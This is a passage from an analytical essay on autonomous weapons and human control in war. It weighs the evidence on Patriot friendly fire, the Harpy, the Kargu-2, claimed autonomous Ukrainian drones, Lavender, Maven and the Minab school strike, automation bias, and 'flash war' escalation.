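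The two figures differ so much because real targets were rare. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles instead of nine and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, about 2 per cent of the engagements would have been wrong. The same software in automatic mode can therefore be reasonable under heavy attack and reckless when the sky holds mostly friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board made much the same point and recommended giving operators more control. That would help only if operators could use it well, and the Army acknowledged in a briefing cited in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied over 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

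### Weapons that hunt for radars

The Defense Science Board also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American F-16 pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy system. The pilot chose to fire at that radar, whereas a loitering munition such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone, attacks radars without a person choosing the target.

Before launching a Harpy drone, the crew sets the area to search and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The drone flies there and circles, for hours if necessary. When it picks up a matching signal, it dives on the source. The crew limits the attack to a type of target, an area and a period, but the drone selects which radar to hit.

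This class of targets is unusually narrow, since few civilians operate military air-defence radars. A radar's crew can also protect themselves by switching it off. But a radar's signal doesn't show who is standing nearby, and doesn't always show which side the radar belongs to. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use Soviet-designed S-300 systems.

There is little doubt about how the Harpy works, but good public evidence of particular Harpy attacks is hard to find. Much of the well-known footage of Israeli loitering munitions, including from the 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, shows a successor, the Harop. An operator can use the Harop's camera to pick the target and break off the attack, so footage of a Harop hitting a radar is not evidence that a machine chose the target.

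### Libya and the Kargu-2

The evidence is much weaker for the case that made autonomous killing famous. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya described the 2020 retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that remotely flown aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating troops and convoys. It said the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". News outlets soon reported that a drone might have killed people on its own for the first time.

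The passage does not establish that, because the "or" leaves open which weapons made which attacks. The panel described what the Kargu-2 had been programmed to do, not what one did on a particular day, and it identified nobody killed by one. The missing data link is also ambiguous, because a drone doesn't need one to finish an attack on a target its operator has already marked. The manufacturer, STM, said that the Kargu-2 cannot attack unless an operator presses the button, though it had an obvious reason to say so. Five years later, *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, an article from the Ukrainian outlet Главком, still describes the episode as a possible autonomous use with no confirmed death.

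### The drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a more definite claim. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a notice with the same headline as the article, reports that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described a test two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area.

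Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports an account given by Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of the drone maker Aero Center, at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. He said a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. By his account, they flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode, in which onboard software searched for targets and attacked whatever it found. The drones had no radio link and sent no video, so nobody could watch them or call them off. Piloted drones flew over afterwards, and he listed the dead and damaged as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

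If this is accurate, people chose the area, the time and the instruction to attack, and software chose the men who died.

The only evidence for the attack is the word of Kokhanovskyy, who was not at the test, according to glavnoe.in.ua. No footage of it has come out, according to 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*. Piloted drones can show that soldiers are dead but not necessarily what killed them, and Chasiv Yar was full of artillery and other drones. The date is also uncertain. Kokhanovskyy placed the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive about two years earlier, but the main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer of 2023, three years earlier. He may have meant a smaller local attack.

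He also has a commercial interest. He is developing systems to intercept Russian attack drones automatically, and Ukrainian rules still require a person to confirm the final attack. He said at the same press event that the government was discussing with companies whether to relax its restrictions.

Kyiv has neither confirmed nor clearly denied the reported test, and is unlikely to confirm it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Danylo Polozhukhno, a major in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told New Scientist that his soldiers do not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator. He had no part in the test, so he could speak only for his own unit.

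Small Wars Journal adds that drones without a link may leave no video or operator's log, so it is hard to judge from the missing footage whether the story is true. The claim is technically plausible, since software that recognises vehicles and people was widely available by 2024. Many outlets repeated it, but none seems to have found another witness. Some also left out the doubt about it. De Roucy-Rochegonde, for example, writes that Kokhanovskyy "revealed" the deaths.

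Tom's Hardware calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that an AI alone has decided to kill people. There is much better evidence that a weapon killed Nathan White in 2003 without any person deciding to fire. Official investigators examined his death, and Hawley explained how it happened. But Patriot's software mistook his aircraft for a missile, whereas the drones near Chasiv Yar were supposedly looking for soldiers.

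Even Kokhanovskyy said that the army never used the method more widely. This may be because of the official ban, or because the method did not work very well. Ten drones for two soldiers and a truck is not obviously better than pilots would have managed. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, drawing on Ars Technica, notes that nobody outside knows how the results compare. It adds that if drones attack anything they find, it takes careful planning to avoid hitting civilians or one's own side.

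### When the pilot chooses and the drone finishes

Ukrainian units openly use a more modest kind of autonomy, called terminal guidance. A pilot flies a drone by video until she sees a target, such as a truck, and marks it on her screen. The software stores what the truck looks like, finds the best match in each new video frame, and steers to keep it in the centre. If jamming or a hill then cuts the radio link, the drone carries on by itself. Polozhukhno told New Scientist about systems like this, which steer themselves to the target over the last metres.

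In this case a person has chosen the truck, but she cannot call off the attack if the link to the drone fails. If it fails when the drone is 300 metres away and flying at 20 metres a second, she cannot stop the attack for the last 15 seconds, even if a child runs into the road. A gunner cannot call back a shell either, but a shell has no tracking software that may switch by mistake to a similar truck driving past, which would kill people in a truck that nobody chose.

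It is hard to say how common terminal guidance is in 2026. Small Wars Journal describes drones operating without a constant link to a person as "fairly common" in Ukraine, but it gives no count, and the description also covers long-range drones flying to a fixed location. It also states that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which can hardly be literally true if ordinary units have software that steers a drone into its target. Главком describes the rule more precisely, as a ban on *full* autonomy at that stage. A person has to identify and confirm the target, and software may do much of the rest.

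### Choosing a target, or a kind of target

When a pilot marks a truck and software finishes the attack, the software is carrying out the pilot's choice of target. A crew that launches a Harpy chooses only a class of targets, within an area and a period. People often call all of this "autonomy", which makes it easy to treat common practice in Ukraine as evidence for what supposedly happened near Chasiv Yar.

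The difference between choosing a target and choosing a class of targets is partly a matter of degree. Suppose an officer has just seen three enemy trucks in an otherwise empty field and sends a drone to attack any truck there within the next five minutes. She has in effect chosen those three trucks. If she gives the same order for a whole town and an entire afternoon, an ambulance or a baker's van may drive into the area, and she can't know which vehicles she has ordered the drone to attack. How much she has decided depends on how many unintended targets could fit the description before the order expires.

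| Weapon | What a person chose | What was left to the machine | Who could still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, the Tornado | To fire at the track | What the track was | The crew |
| Patriot, the F/A-18 | Automatic mode, and later to ready the launchers | Whether to fire, and at what | The crew, briefly |
| Harpy | Area, period and type of radar | Which radar | Nobody, once it attacks |
| Drones near Chasiv Yar, as claimed | Area, time and "anything found" | Which people and vehicles | Nobody |
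| Terminal guidance | The truck | The last part of the flight | The pilot, until the link fails |
| Anti-personnel mine | The ground | The moment, and so the victim | Nobody nearby, unless they find it |

The Kargu-2 is missing because nobody has established what its operators chose.

The mine's row is similar to the row for the drones near Chasiv Yar. In both cases a person picks a place, leaves, and doesn't learn who died until later, if at all. The mine is worse in that it can kill a farmer decades after the war it was laid for, whereas a quadcopter's battery lasts less than an hour. The mine's targeting is also cruder, since a pressure fuse responds to weight and cannot distinguish a soldier from a child, while software might be able to.

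Autonomous weapons are new mainly because they can search for targets. A mine threatens only people who come to it, so an army can mark a minefield and civilians can keep out. A drone that searched a strip 100 metres wide at 10 metres a second would cover a square kilometre in about 17 minutes, and ten drones would cover it in less than two. People in that area could not avoid the drones by staying where they are. An army could also send the drones somewhere else the next morning, whereas moving a minefield takes a lot of dangerous work.

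Attacks without a human decision on the target are not entirely new. In 1979 the US Navy introduced the CAPTOR, a deep-water mine that identified submarines by their sound and released a torpedo to chase them. Few people thought it had altered the nature of war. But a submarine at sea is easier to distinguish from its surroundings than a soldier in a town. Extending the method to people on land is a real change, though there is currently little evidence that this has happened in combat.

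When Patriot hit the F/A-18, software selected the individual target and fired, as it does in a Harpy and supposedly did near Chasiv Yar. In the Tornado case, people made both decisions but relied on the software's wrong identification. Pilots who use terminal guidance also make both decisions. In all these cases, people decided whom they were at war with, why, and whether to attack or defend in a given place. The F/A-18 case comes closest to an exception because nobody decided to use force at that moment, but someone had decided to leave the system in a mode that allowed it to fire.

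People also kept control of the scale of the attacks, partly because a Harpy or a small attack drone destroys itself when it hits. An officer who launches ten has authorised at most ten attacks, whatever targets the software selects. A machine that could reload and stay at the front for months would have no such limit, so its commander would be leaving the software to determine how many people to kill as well as which ones.

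## Human approval without human judgment

Governments usually answer fears about machines choosing targets by promising that a person will approve every attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces in the 2026 war with Iran, made this promise in a video on 11 March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added, as DefenseScoop reported, that AI can turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". If AI shortens the search for a photograph, an officer gains time to study it, but the promise means much less if the studying itself is cut to seconds.

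A person has *formal control* over an attack if it cannot go ahead until she approves it. She has *effective control* if she also has the time, the information and the authority to refuse for a reason. An officer who has an hour but only the photograph that the software used cannot discover that the photograph is out of date. If she has a new photograph but only five seconds, she will probably miss what has changed. If she has both a new photograph and an hour, but her commander punishes refusals, she may approve a target she doubts. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had formal control but very little effective control.

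### Whether an approval is a decision

Any approval is arguably a human decision. The attack would not have happened without it, and the officer who gave it knew what would follow and could have said no. Similarly, someone who signs a contract without reading it is still bound by it.

A person who signs a contract is responsible for its terms, but the signature doesn't show that he chose them. We can test whether an officer who approves a strike chose the target by asking if she would have answered differently had it been the wrong one. If she would have approved a baker as readily as a militant, her answer didn't depend on who the man on the screen was. In that case the software selected him, and a timer that released the weapon after 20 seconds would have had the same effect as her approval.

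Under this test, an officer can rely on software without checking its output and still exercise judgment, just as a doctor can prescribe a drug based on a blood test without repeating the test. We call the prescription the doctor's decision because she has reasons for relying on the laboratory. She knows roughly how often it is wrong, and she would order another test if the result didn't fit the patient. The officer needs similar reasons for relying on the software.

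When a reviewer has only formal control, someone at a higher level has usually decided that the software's choices are good enough to act on with little checking. This delegates the choices in advance, as with the Harpy, even though the rules describe the software as decision support and put a person in the loop. The main difference from the Harpy is that an army can restore effective control over its software's proposals at any time by slowing down.

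### Lavender

The best-known allegation of approval without judgment concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in April 2024 in the publications +972 and Local Call. According to Fortune (2024), the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants and marked up to 37,000 of them. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

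Someone has to choose the cut-off score above which a person becomes a target. Suppose 5,000 people score above 90 and 20,000 score above 70. An officer who lowers the cut-off from 90 to 70 adds 15,000 names without looking at any of them. That choice matters more than any single approval made later.

According to a passage reproduced by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the system had picked someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

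The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from one officer describing his own habit, and other officers may have taken more or less time. Later accounts have treated it as a general rule. De Roucy-Rochegonde, for example, writes that Lavender left operators only a few dozen seconds to validate a target. The 10 per cent figure is the reported share of marked people whom the system had wrongly identified, not the share of civilians among the dead, so it would not count a militant's family killed in the same house.

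What the officer did with his 20 seconds matters more than their number. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 people, of whom 100 are not militants, and suppose that five of those 100 are women and all the real militants are men. Four imaginary reviewers go through the list:

| Reviewer | Wrong targets refused | Right targets refused | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% |
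| Tosses a coin | 50 of 100 | 450 of 900 | 10% |
| Checks only that the target is male | 5 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 9.5% |
| Weighs the evidence on each person | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 2.3% |

A reviewer exercises judgment to the extent that he refuses wrong targets more often than right ones. His approval rate alone shows little about this. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would refuse half the list, but the targets he approved would be no better than the software's, while a careful reviewer of excellent software would approve nearly everything. By this measure, a reviewer who checks only the target's sex exercises almost no judgment.

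The Israeli army rejected the account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called its information systems "merely tools for analysts" and said its analysts had orders to verify independently that each target was lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army described Lavender to the Guardian as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".

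Some of this fits with what the officers said. Software that ranks people by combining intelligence sources could be described as either a database or an AI system. An army can also truthfully say that it requires independent checks even if its officers skip them. But the two accounts conflict on whether the system tried to predict who was a militant, and on whether officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the army opens its systems to them. Testimony from six insiders is much stronger evidence than a rumour, but they are anonymous, and nobody has published the records that would settle the matter.

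If the officers are right, software largely selected which individuals to attack. People decided almost everything else, including the cut-off, how little checking to do and which weapons to use. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* reports that the army chose to drop unguided bombs on some targets because it did not want to use expensive ones on what an intelligence officer called "garbage targets".

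### Nine hundred strikes in twelve hours

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners used the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir. Officers can plan a strike in it by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of hours or days, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven also takes in data from language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

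De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that Maven helped to strike more than 900 targets in the first twelve hours. This is an average of at least one every 48 seconds (12 × 3,600 ÷ 900), which seems to prove that nobody had time to think.

The figure seems to come from a post on X by Jennifer Griffin of Fox News. RBC-Ukraine's account of it, *US massive operation*, says American forces carried out about 900 *strikes* and doesn't mention Maven. UNN's *US and allies launched nearly 900 strikes on Iran* says she cited a Pentagon official, and also counts strikes by America's partners. The number then appeared in articles about AI. *AI is actively involved in the war with Iran*, a repost of a Guardian article, puts almost 900 American and Israeli strikes next to warnings about bombing faster than "the speed of thought". In this way, a count of strikes across the whole air campaign became a count of targets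 for one program, Maven.

On 2 March, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave an official count of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Forces News' *One thousand five hundred strikes in 24 hours* gives a larger number for the same day because it counts strikes rather than targets, and several missiles may hit one base.

Neither 48 nor 86 seconds is the time anyone spent on a decision. A teacher who hands back 90 essays in an hour did not mark each of them in 40 seconds. Even if all the work took place during the bombing, many people would have shared it. For a process that runs steadily,

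average time spent on each target = number of targets in preparation at once × time between strikes

At one strike every 48 seconds, each target gets 20 minutes of preparation if 25 are being prepared at once, and eight hours if 600 are. Each would get 48 seconds only if one person handled all 900 targets one after another.

Most of the targeting work probably came before the attack. *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* (Lopez, 2026) reports Caine's statement that the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of planning "against this particular target set", and that the opening salvos hit "hundreds of preplanned targets". Caine had good reason to make the operation sound careful, but armies do keep such target lists. His account also makes it hard to take literally the claim, which The Decoder repeats from earlier reports, that Claude suggested roughly 1,000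 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

The later pace of strikes is more interesting than the first twelve hours. Central Command's count had reached only about 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so the second day added roughly 250. That would make sense if the forces had used up much of a prepared list. The total then passed 2,000 by 5 March, as Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported, and 5,500 by 11 March, an average of nearly 600 a day between those dates. That week is the better place to look for hurried approvals, since planners had to find or revise targets while the war went on, but the totals don't measure how long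 a reviewer spent on each target.

Vision of Humanity reports that American forces had set a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. Cooper's remark about hours becoming seconds does not confirm that they reached it, although Vision of Humanity suggests it does. He gave no number of decisions, and 1,000 targets in a day is a twenty-fourth of that rate. A "tactical decision" might also be as small as assigning an aircraft to a tanker.

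### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), citing reporting by Drop Site News, lists at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, while de Roucy-Rochegonde gives a total of 168. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike.

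The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall separating them appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Air Force Times, and by 2026 the school had its own website. The American military's preliminary finding was that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (New York Times, 11 March, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike*, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called this a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

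More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Sources told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise found that a chatbot had apparently not been decisive. Semafor adds that reviewers who did not compare old satellite pictures with current ones would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. More time with the old pictures, or more authority, would not have given these reviewers the information they lacked.

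Later accounts suggest that the military did have the information. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the officers choosing targets missed the analyst's note because their systems did not communicate with the one that held it. In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The New Arab's summary of the CNN story, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), says that the platform used to develop targets had such warnings built in.

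De Roucy-Rochegonde takes Minab as a sign that trust in machines can replace the checking of facts, because no AI program had identified the intelligence as obsolete. According to CNN, however, software did warn that old intelligence needed checking, and senior people overrode the warning. If so, their mistake was to trust the software too little, which complicates her use of the case.

In October, Bloomberg News reported that the Pentagon's investigators had found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on artificial intelligence all contributed. This is the strongest evidence against AI so far. But "over-reliance" could mean that software proposed the school, that officers assumed it had already checked the site, or only that they had cut the number of human checkers because they had software. Over-reliance is also consistent with the ignored alerts, since the same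 officers could have accepted a program's list and dismissed its warnings.

The investigators' report had been nearly complete for months, and Pentagon officials planned to withhold it until after the elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November the causes had still not been officially stated, according to 72news.ru, a Russian site relaying The Atlantic. Nearly every account mentions outdated intelligence. Claims about AI's role rest on anonymous descriptions of a document the public has not seen.

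### Automation bias

Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. A person may follow wrong advice, such as by approving a target that the software has misidentified, or overlook a problem because the software has not flagged it. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports the worry that officers reviewing Maven's targets "may rely too much on the system".

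Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most prone to this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, whose AI industries differ in size, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in an experiment. After giving a first answer, participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also measured each person's knowledge of AI and experience using it.

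People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the source of the advice.

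This is worrying for armies, because an officer who has taken a short course on a new system may belong to the group with a little experience. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge and did not train anybody, so it cannot show that a short course would make a cautious officer too trusting, or that a longer one would correct that.

The participants were also members of the public, and nobody died if they were wrong. Training, legal advisers and colleagues should help officers judge targets, but officers also have superiors who want results, and they may be tired or under fire. Hawley's account of the Patriot crews suggests that military training can itself teach people to trust a machine too readily. The experiment is therefore good evidence that automation bias varies with experience, but weak evidence of how often an officer would approve a wrong target.

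A survey experiment also misses the effect of reviewing targets routinely over a long period. If software is wrong about one target in a hundred on average, a reviewer has a 37 per cent chance of seeing 100 in a row without an error (0.99 to the power of 100). By then she may have stopped expecting one. Better software produces fewer wrong targets but also gives reviewers less practice at refusing them, so an army can't assume that the person and the program will catch each other's mistakes.

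### Old maps and new software

The failures at Minab could all have happened without AI. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency nearby, but it relied on maps that did not show the embassy's new site, and military databases still listed the old address. An intelligence officer doubted the target but lacked either the authority or the right contact to stop the attack. People had formal control at every stage, but they did not have correct information.

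This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks only machines could have caused what happened at Minab. A similar reply applies to Gaza, where a commander could have ordered officers to spend 20 seconds on each name from a handwritten list. But software still makes a difference. Preparing a target used to take many people a long time, which limited how many targets could be approved with poor checking. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an American army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

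Whether that is dangerous depends on what the other 1,980 people were doing. If they were copying coordinates between systems, an army can do without them and may make fewer typing errors. But if some of them were looking at the targets, the army has lost chances to notice a mistake. Suppose each person who handles a target has a 5 per cent chance of knowing that the targeted building is now a school. If ten people work independently, the chance that at least one of them knows is about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for one person.

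Software might also have picked out the wall at Minab by comparing new satellite images with old ones for every site on the list, a task too tedious for people to do well thousands of times. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, told Fortune (2026) that AI has shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. A commander still chooses whether to use the hours saved for checking or for more strikes.

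Lavender and Minab both concern the choice of targets. Governments decided to fight Hamas and Iran, and Caine says President Trump gave the final order for the Iran operation the afternoon before it began, so neither case removes political purpose or an opposing will from war. They matter more for the degree standard. If leaders believe their officers choose every target when the officers are only agreeing with software, those leaders may badly misjudge who controls the violence. This danger is greater with formal approval than with an openly autonomous weapon, because a captain who switches the Phalanx to automatic knows what she has handed over.

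An army could measure how much judgment its reviewers exercise. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons among the real X-rays to find out whether their screeners notice. A targeting headquarters could similarly add known schools and clinics to the proposed targets, with a safeguard to stop any real attack on them, and count how many its officers approve. If they approved most of them, the headquarters would know that requiring human approval did little except delay strikes.

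## Political purpose, and wars that machines might start or escalate

Someone who thinks the nature of war will not change can accept every prediction about speed. Clausewitz wrote that war has its own grammar but not its own logic. Machines may transform the grammar, which is how the fighting proceeds, but the logic is the reason for fighting, and that comes from policy. A drone that fires over Donetsk is carrying out a purpose that people gave it, not one of its own. The same is true of an artillery shell, which still serves a human purpose even though nobody can reconsider the decision once the shell is in flight.

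The fifth step of the speed argument is that human decision belongs to the nature of war. This reply rejects that step, at least for decisions made during the fighting. War requires people to decide what the fighting is for. The wars in Ukraine and Iran clearly meet this requirement, whatever software did later, because Russia's leaders chose to invade Ukraine and President Trump ordered the bombing of Iran.

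Clausewitz wrote that no one starts a war, "or rather, no one in his senses ought to do so", without being clear about what he means to achieve. His qualification makes the claim partly advice, which governments sometimes ignore.

Fighting can also continue after its political purpose has ended. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Ghent, because the news was still crossing the Atlantic. The soldiers were following orders, but their governments no longer needed the battle. If war is to be an instrument of policy, a government must be able to stop or redirect it as well as start it. Slow messages prevented that in 1815, and autonomous weapons could also prevent it by acting faster than governments can respond.

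### Four minutes in a disputed strait

Suppose two states, A and B, claim the same strait and patrol it with crewless boats. Ministers in both states have approved a rule that a boat may return fire if attacked. At 2.00 a.m. one of B's boats fires a warning shot across the bow of one of A's. A sailor would recognise the warning, but the software on A's boat classifies the shot as an attack and fires back. B's boat then returns fire under the same rule, and other boats nearby join in. No minister hears of the fighting until 2.04, when a duty officer reaches one by telephone. Both governments soon order their boats to stop, but by then three boats have sunk and stray shells have killed nine sailors on a coastguard ship.

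*Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes scenarios by the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in which clashes involving underwater drones escalate into war. In one of them, a system's failure to understand a warning shot contributes to the escalation.

Whether the four minutes count as an accident or the start of a war can depend on what happens afterwards. Neither government was trying to impose its will on the other at 2.00, so the episode looks like an accident. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for torpedo boats. Fishermen died and the British public was furious, but the two governments sent the matter to an international commission and Russia paid compensation. People fired those guns, so people as well as machines can shoot at another country without their government's decision. But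 if A bombs B's naval base at dawn, historians may well date the war from 2.00, when nobody in either capital had chosen anything.

Alternatively, the ministers authorised the fight in advance when they approved the rule. That makes them responsible for what the boats did, but it doesn't follow that they chose a war. They could foresee a boat sinking an attacker, but hardly a fight in which both sides were returning fire and neither had attacked. Each rule was defensive and sensible by itself, but no one had approved the two together, because neither government had seen the other's software.

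By the definition standard, the exchange was not a war, because it was violence without a political purpose. This shows a gap in the reply from policy. Every shot was meant to protect a boat, but the four minutes of fighting served nobody's purpose, so the reply holds for each shot but not for the fight as a whole. Still, the definition standard adds little to calling the exchange an accident. On either view it was not a war, and only the accident view explains how it could become one.

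I expect most governments would treat the fight as an accident for which ministers must answer. If ministers could have stopped the boats at 2.04 but let them continue because the fight was going well, it would have had a political purpose from then on. The case is harder if they cannot stop the boats because jamming has cut the radio links, and automated depots keep reloading the guns for a month. It would then be strange to call the fight an accident, and no policy would be directing it. Such a fight would need a supply system that runs without people, which no navy has.

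### Flash wars and flash crashes

Paul Scharre calls an escalation like the one in the strait a "flash war". In his book *Army of None* (2018) he compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

US regulators found that an investment fund had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by how much others were trading and ignored the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, before regaining most of the loss. Prices steadied after the Chicago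 exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds.

The boats in the strait could interact in a similar way. Suppose each side takes ten seconds to reply and fires 20 per cent more than it received. If the first burst is one round, the twenty-fourth reply, four minutes later, is about 80 rounds (1.2 to the power of 24). If each side instead fires 20 per cent less than it received, the exchange fades out after a total of about five rounds.

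The growth comes from the size of the replies, not their speed. Human gunners who took half an hour over each reply would reach the same 80 rounds in 12 hours, though by then someone would have telephoned to try to stop the exchange. A government could therefore prevent this kind of escalation even at machine speed by programming its boats to reply with less force than they receive, or to withdraw after the first exchange. It would lose more boats, and might worry that the enemy would take advantage.

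A flash war would be worse than the flash crash Scharre compares it to. As he points out, war has no referee who can call a time-out. An exchange can halt trading for everyone, and after the crash the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Nobody can halt a battle between two hostile navies in the same way, or reverse the sinking of a ship. A market also tends to recover because low prices attract buyers, whereas a side that is losing a battle may have more reason to escalate.

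Physical limits also make a flash war less likely. Trading programs can interact thousands of times a second, but a boat has to aim, reload and eventually return to port for more shells. Cyber attacks are more like trading, because one program can respond to another without anything having to move.

De Roucy-Rochegonde fears that a war between two powers with equally advanced AI would run at machine speed, with each system treating the other's adjustments as threats. She contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other, hesitate and back down. She suggests that leaders in the next such crisis might have minutes or even seconds.

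That is plausible for the boats. But in 1962 Kennedy had days partly because he chose a naval blockade over an immediate air strike, and Soviet ships took time to cross the Atlantic. Better software would not have sped up the ships. It might have made an air strike look more attractive, but Kennedy would still have had to order it.

### Launch-on-warning and Perimeter

Nuclear planners faced these problems long before AI. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Under a policy of *launch-on-warning*, a government fires its own missiles when its sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads can destroy them on the ground. Detecting the attack and transmitting the launch order take up much of the 30 minutes, so a president may have less than ten minutes to decide.

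Warning systems have raised false alarms before. In November 1979 a training exercise on the computers of the North American air-defence command looked like a massive Soviet attack until officers checked the radars and satellites and found nothing. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had probably detected sunlight on clouds.

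A leader who launched on a false alarm would start a nuclear war while believing he was answering one, much as each boat in the strait was "returning" fire. He would still have a political purpose, even if it was badly mistaken. Launch-on-warning therefore keeps a person in the loop, but that person has little time to decide and must rely on information from machines.

The Soviet *Perimeter* system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, delegated more to machines. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, publicized it in 1993. According to former Soviet officials, the leadership could switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If they detected these and the system could no longer reach the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. The officers could then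 fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers, but by most accounts they never built it.

With Perimeter in place, a Soviet leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Automating part of the decision to retaliate therefore gave people more time to decide whether to launch, an effect that those who make the speed argument tend to overlook.

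Perimeter also shows that a threat's political purpose can be gone by the time the threat is carried out. The threat to retaliate was meant to deter an attack. Had Perimeter ever carried it out, deterrence would already have failed, and the government that made the threat might no longer have existed. The officers in the bunker could have acted from revenge or duty, but they could hardly have advanced any political aim. A war could therefore have ended in violence with no political purpose without any AI, so if this possibility changes the nature of war, it did so decades ago.

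### Machines that fire and machines that advise

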